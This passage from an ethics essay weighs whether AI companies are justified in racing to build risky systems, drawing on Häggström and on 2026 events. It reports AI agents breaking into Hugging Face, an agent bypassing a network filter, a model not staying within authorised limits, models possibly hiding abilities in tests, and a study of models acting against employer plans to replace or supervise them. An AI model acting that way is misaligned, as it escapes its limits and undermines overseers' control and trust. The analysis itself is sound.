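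Nobody has asked the farmer to consent to the risk. Häggström doubts that informed consent, as doctors understand it, can work for advanced AI projects, because giving everyone a veto would stop them, as it would stop geoengineering. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. No country has held such an election, and if the United States did, about 96% of the people at risk would still have no vote. A conscientious executive can't solve this problem, but she can tell the public what might go wrong as plainly as she tells her colleagues, and she won't treat people's silence as agreement.

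She would also look for safer ways to get the same benefits. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been helping biologists for years, and it can't make plans or send emails. Other benefits may require more general systems, but a company could build those later, when it had better tests. Bostrom is right that people would die in the meantime. Still, she has to compare building now with building later. Comparing it with never building at all would make her decision look easier than it is.

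### Why the companies continue

Häggström thinks the people in charge can't plausibly be unaware of the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25%. Both signed an open letter about extinction from AI in 2023. Their candour is to their credit, but it also means they can't plead ignorance, so if their reasons for taking the risk are inadequate, they are reckless and not merely negligent.

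Häggström suggests four explanations for what the companies do, while admitting that speculation about other people's psychology can be unfair:

- They think that if they don't build it, someone else will.
- Each company believes it is important for humanity that it gets there before the others.
- They have a macho confidence that they will solve the safety problems in time.
- The market and the companies' own finances reward speed in the short term.

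He believes all four contribute, but insists that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. Athanassoulis and Ross would ask whether each reflects an accurate view of the situation and a proportionate response to it. Short-term profit clearly isn't a proportionate reason for risking everybody's life. Confidence might be reasonable if the developers had good evidence for it, but Häggström finds three faults in the tests they rely on. No finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use. A clever enough model could hide its abilities during testing. Employees also have to use a model to test it, so if it is dangerously good at manipulating people, they will be the first it can manipulate.

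Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* also puts the burden of proof on developers, though it doesn't conclude that anyone should prohibit the research. If Häggström is right about the tests, nobody can meet that burden yet, so for now it makes little difference that the paper doesn't call for a ban.

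In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson (2023) says that curiosity and wonder are a central part of why he wants models like GPT in the world. These are admirable traits in a scientist, and few people are so frank about their motives. But Faust staked his own soul, whereas someone who would accept a 2% chance of everyone dying to learn the answers to great questions is staking the lives of people who may not care about those questions. According to Häggström, Aaronson also argues that so many other things threaten humanity that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the 2% risk. This is a much better reason, because the people exposed to the risk could share it.

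### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The belief that someone else will build the system isn't by itself a reason to build it. If my neighbour's house is going to be burgled anyway, I still shouldn't burgle it. Developers also have to claim that they would do it better. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that several extremely rich organisations whose goals don't match humanity's wellbeing are openly pursuing artificial general intelligence, and will probably continue. It concludes that developers with better intentions shouldn't hold back too much, so that they can at least provide a counterbalance.

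This can be a serious moral reason. Suppose a reckless company is going to build an advanced system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company could build one with a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system matters, the overall risk falls to 15%, which saves 400 million lives in expectation. An executive who stayed out only to avoid being personally involved would seem more self-absorbed than virtuous.

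But two companies in a race are likely to hurry. If hurrying makes each company's system 50% more dangerous, the overall risk rises to 22.5%, and the careful company would have done better to stay out. With these figures, joining lowers the overall risk only if it raises each company's risk by less than a third. The executive has to estimate that increase as well as her own company's carefulness, and she has an incentive to underestimate the increase.

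Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept, and that this advice ignored his integrity. George could at least do some good by working slowly, but a careful AI company has to keep up with its competitors, because if it falls behind, its care no longer affects what the winner builds.

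The argument from worse competitors is also unusual because it uses the agent's character as one of the reasons for the act. Anna and Ben could discuss whether to test the heart pump without asking which of them was the better person. But an executive who says someone worse will build the system is claiming that her own company is better. Even Thomson and Scanlon would have to accept that this difference matters, since a more careful company's system is less likely to kill people.

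So she needs better evidence for her claim than her own conviction. By Häggström's account, the founders of DeepMind wanted superintelligence to benefit all of humanity, the founders of OpenAI had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. They can't all have been right that the world needed them in particular, and each new company gave the others one more reason to hurry. An AI company can't check its predictions about extinction as Nadia checked hers about parts, but it could let people who would gain nothing from its success examine its safety work and publish what they find.

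If the company passes that examination, it has a reason to stay in the race, but that doesn't entitle it to release an inadequately tested model because a rival is about to release one. Developers will reply that they need the sales to pay for the research that keeps them in front. That may be true, but they could say the same about every release, and so would keep making exceptions.

A company that sincerely accepted the argument would also want to change the circumstances that made it necessary. Häggström compares the combination of "someone else will" and market pressure to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Players can sometimes escape by making a binding agreement. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States, followed by international treaties. He thinks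 people who object by citing China forget that its leaders are probably no keener than American leaders to destroy the world. We should therefore expect a sincere company to support rules that bind both it and its competitors, and to use any lead it gains to improve safety.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the argument about worse competitors, since a company that stops while others catch up may lose the chance to build the system first. But if every company adopted the same rule, only the leader would ever pause, and only until it lost its lead.

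The promise had worked rather like Nadia's arrangement with her outside reviewer. If she took back the power to overrule him a year before her most dangerous test, her colleagues would want to know what had changed. Anthropic could answer that the race had changed, and that openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it when the time comes, which seems fair. But a company might adopt the new rule either because it feared what its rivals might build or because it feared losing customers to them, so we can infer little about motive from the change.

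In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it afterwards paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it classified a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity. Two days later it began to release Astra, with the model's full hacking abilities available only to a small group of testers.

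According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. At the end of the month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

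These decisions are better evidence of character than a speech about safety, because they cost the company time and probably money. Near misses can make people bolder, but OpenAI at least stopped to look at what had happened. But it stopped after things had gone wrong, resumed, and had to stop again within a month. I would count the stops in the company's favor, but I would also want to know why things kept going wrong.

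The record doesn't show why OpenAI stopped. Its directors may have been worried about harm to strangers, lawsuits, or selling customers an agent that ignores instructions. The interviews with developers suggested that concern for the product can protect other people too. Outsiders also disagree about which incident prompted the September pause, since the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. We would learn more about the company's motives from a pause it began before any accident, while its rivals were gaining on it.

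Heeding every warning isn't a virtue either. Phillips's hero is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He was right to disregard the warning because he had a reason to think this particular one was mistaken.

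OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, but called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. Häggström finds this eerily similar to a report by Manhattan Project physicists, who thought it very unlikely that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere but wanted more work on the question. The comparison isn't exact, because the physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the first explosion. It is still fair to ask what findings would have made either group stop.

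On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. One would expect this from someone who builds dangerous systems only because he fears worse builders. But a company near the front might also welcome a slower race, because its rivals would find it harder to overtake.

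Ten days later Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. This broke no promise, because Amodei had asked for a joint effort and Anthropic had not committed to slowing down alone. But it means we can't yet say what Anthropic would give up for a slower pace. We may learn more about that from the evaluators than from the essay, provided they are free to publish findings that embarrass their hosts.

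On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Signing it required the companies to give up almost nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of good character. Keeping to it could be strong evidence, because nobody can force them to. If a company delays a profitable release because an auditor objects, fear of a fine can't explain the delay, so the delay is better evidence of the company's character. But we would have to hear about the objection first, and the companies have a strong incentive to overstate their compliance.

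### AI agents as risk-takers

AI agents also take risks. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk or have one that its developers choose. Developers could also try to make the agent virtuous.

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained versions of the same models on answers revised to fit different written "constitutions". The "virtuous" constitution draws on Aristotle and promotes excellence, honesty, justice and autonomy, while the "subordinate" one promotes obedience to humans.

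They put each version of a model called Qwen3.5-35B through 2,400 runs of office scenarios in which its employer planned, for example, to replace it or supervise it more closely. The virtuous version acted against the plan in 51.2% of runs, and the subordinate version in 29.3%. In 2,460 further runs, the employer ordered something harmful. The virtuous version carried out the order in 8.5% of runs, and the subordinate version in 63.0%.

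The paper's title overstates the first result. Acting against a plan could mean just arguing with it, as a conscientious employee might. A version trained only to be helpful acted against a plan in 54.3% of runs, so virtue training didn't make this model more resistant. With the smaller Mistral-7B, however, extra virtue training raised agreement from 32.3% to 52.9% with statements that Del Pinal and colleagues consider dangerous.

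*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that character would make an AI system's behaviour robust, but not necessarily good. The behaviour of these models may not even be robust. When a drug company's managers ordered a launch despite their chief medical officer's written warning, the virtuous version authorised the shipment in 48.3% of runs.
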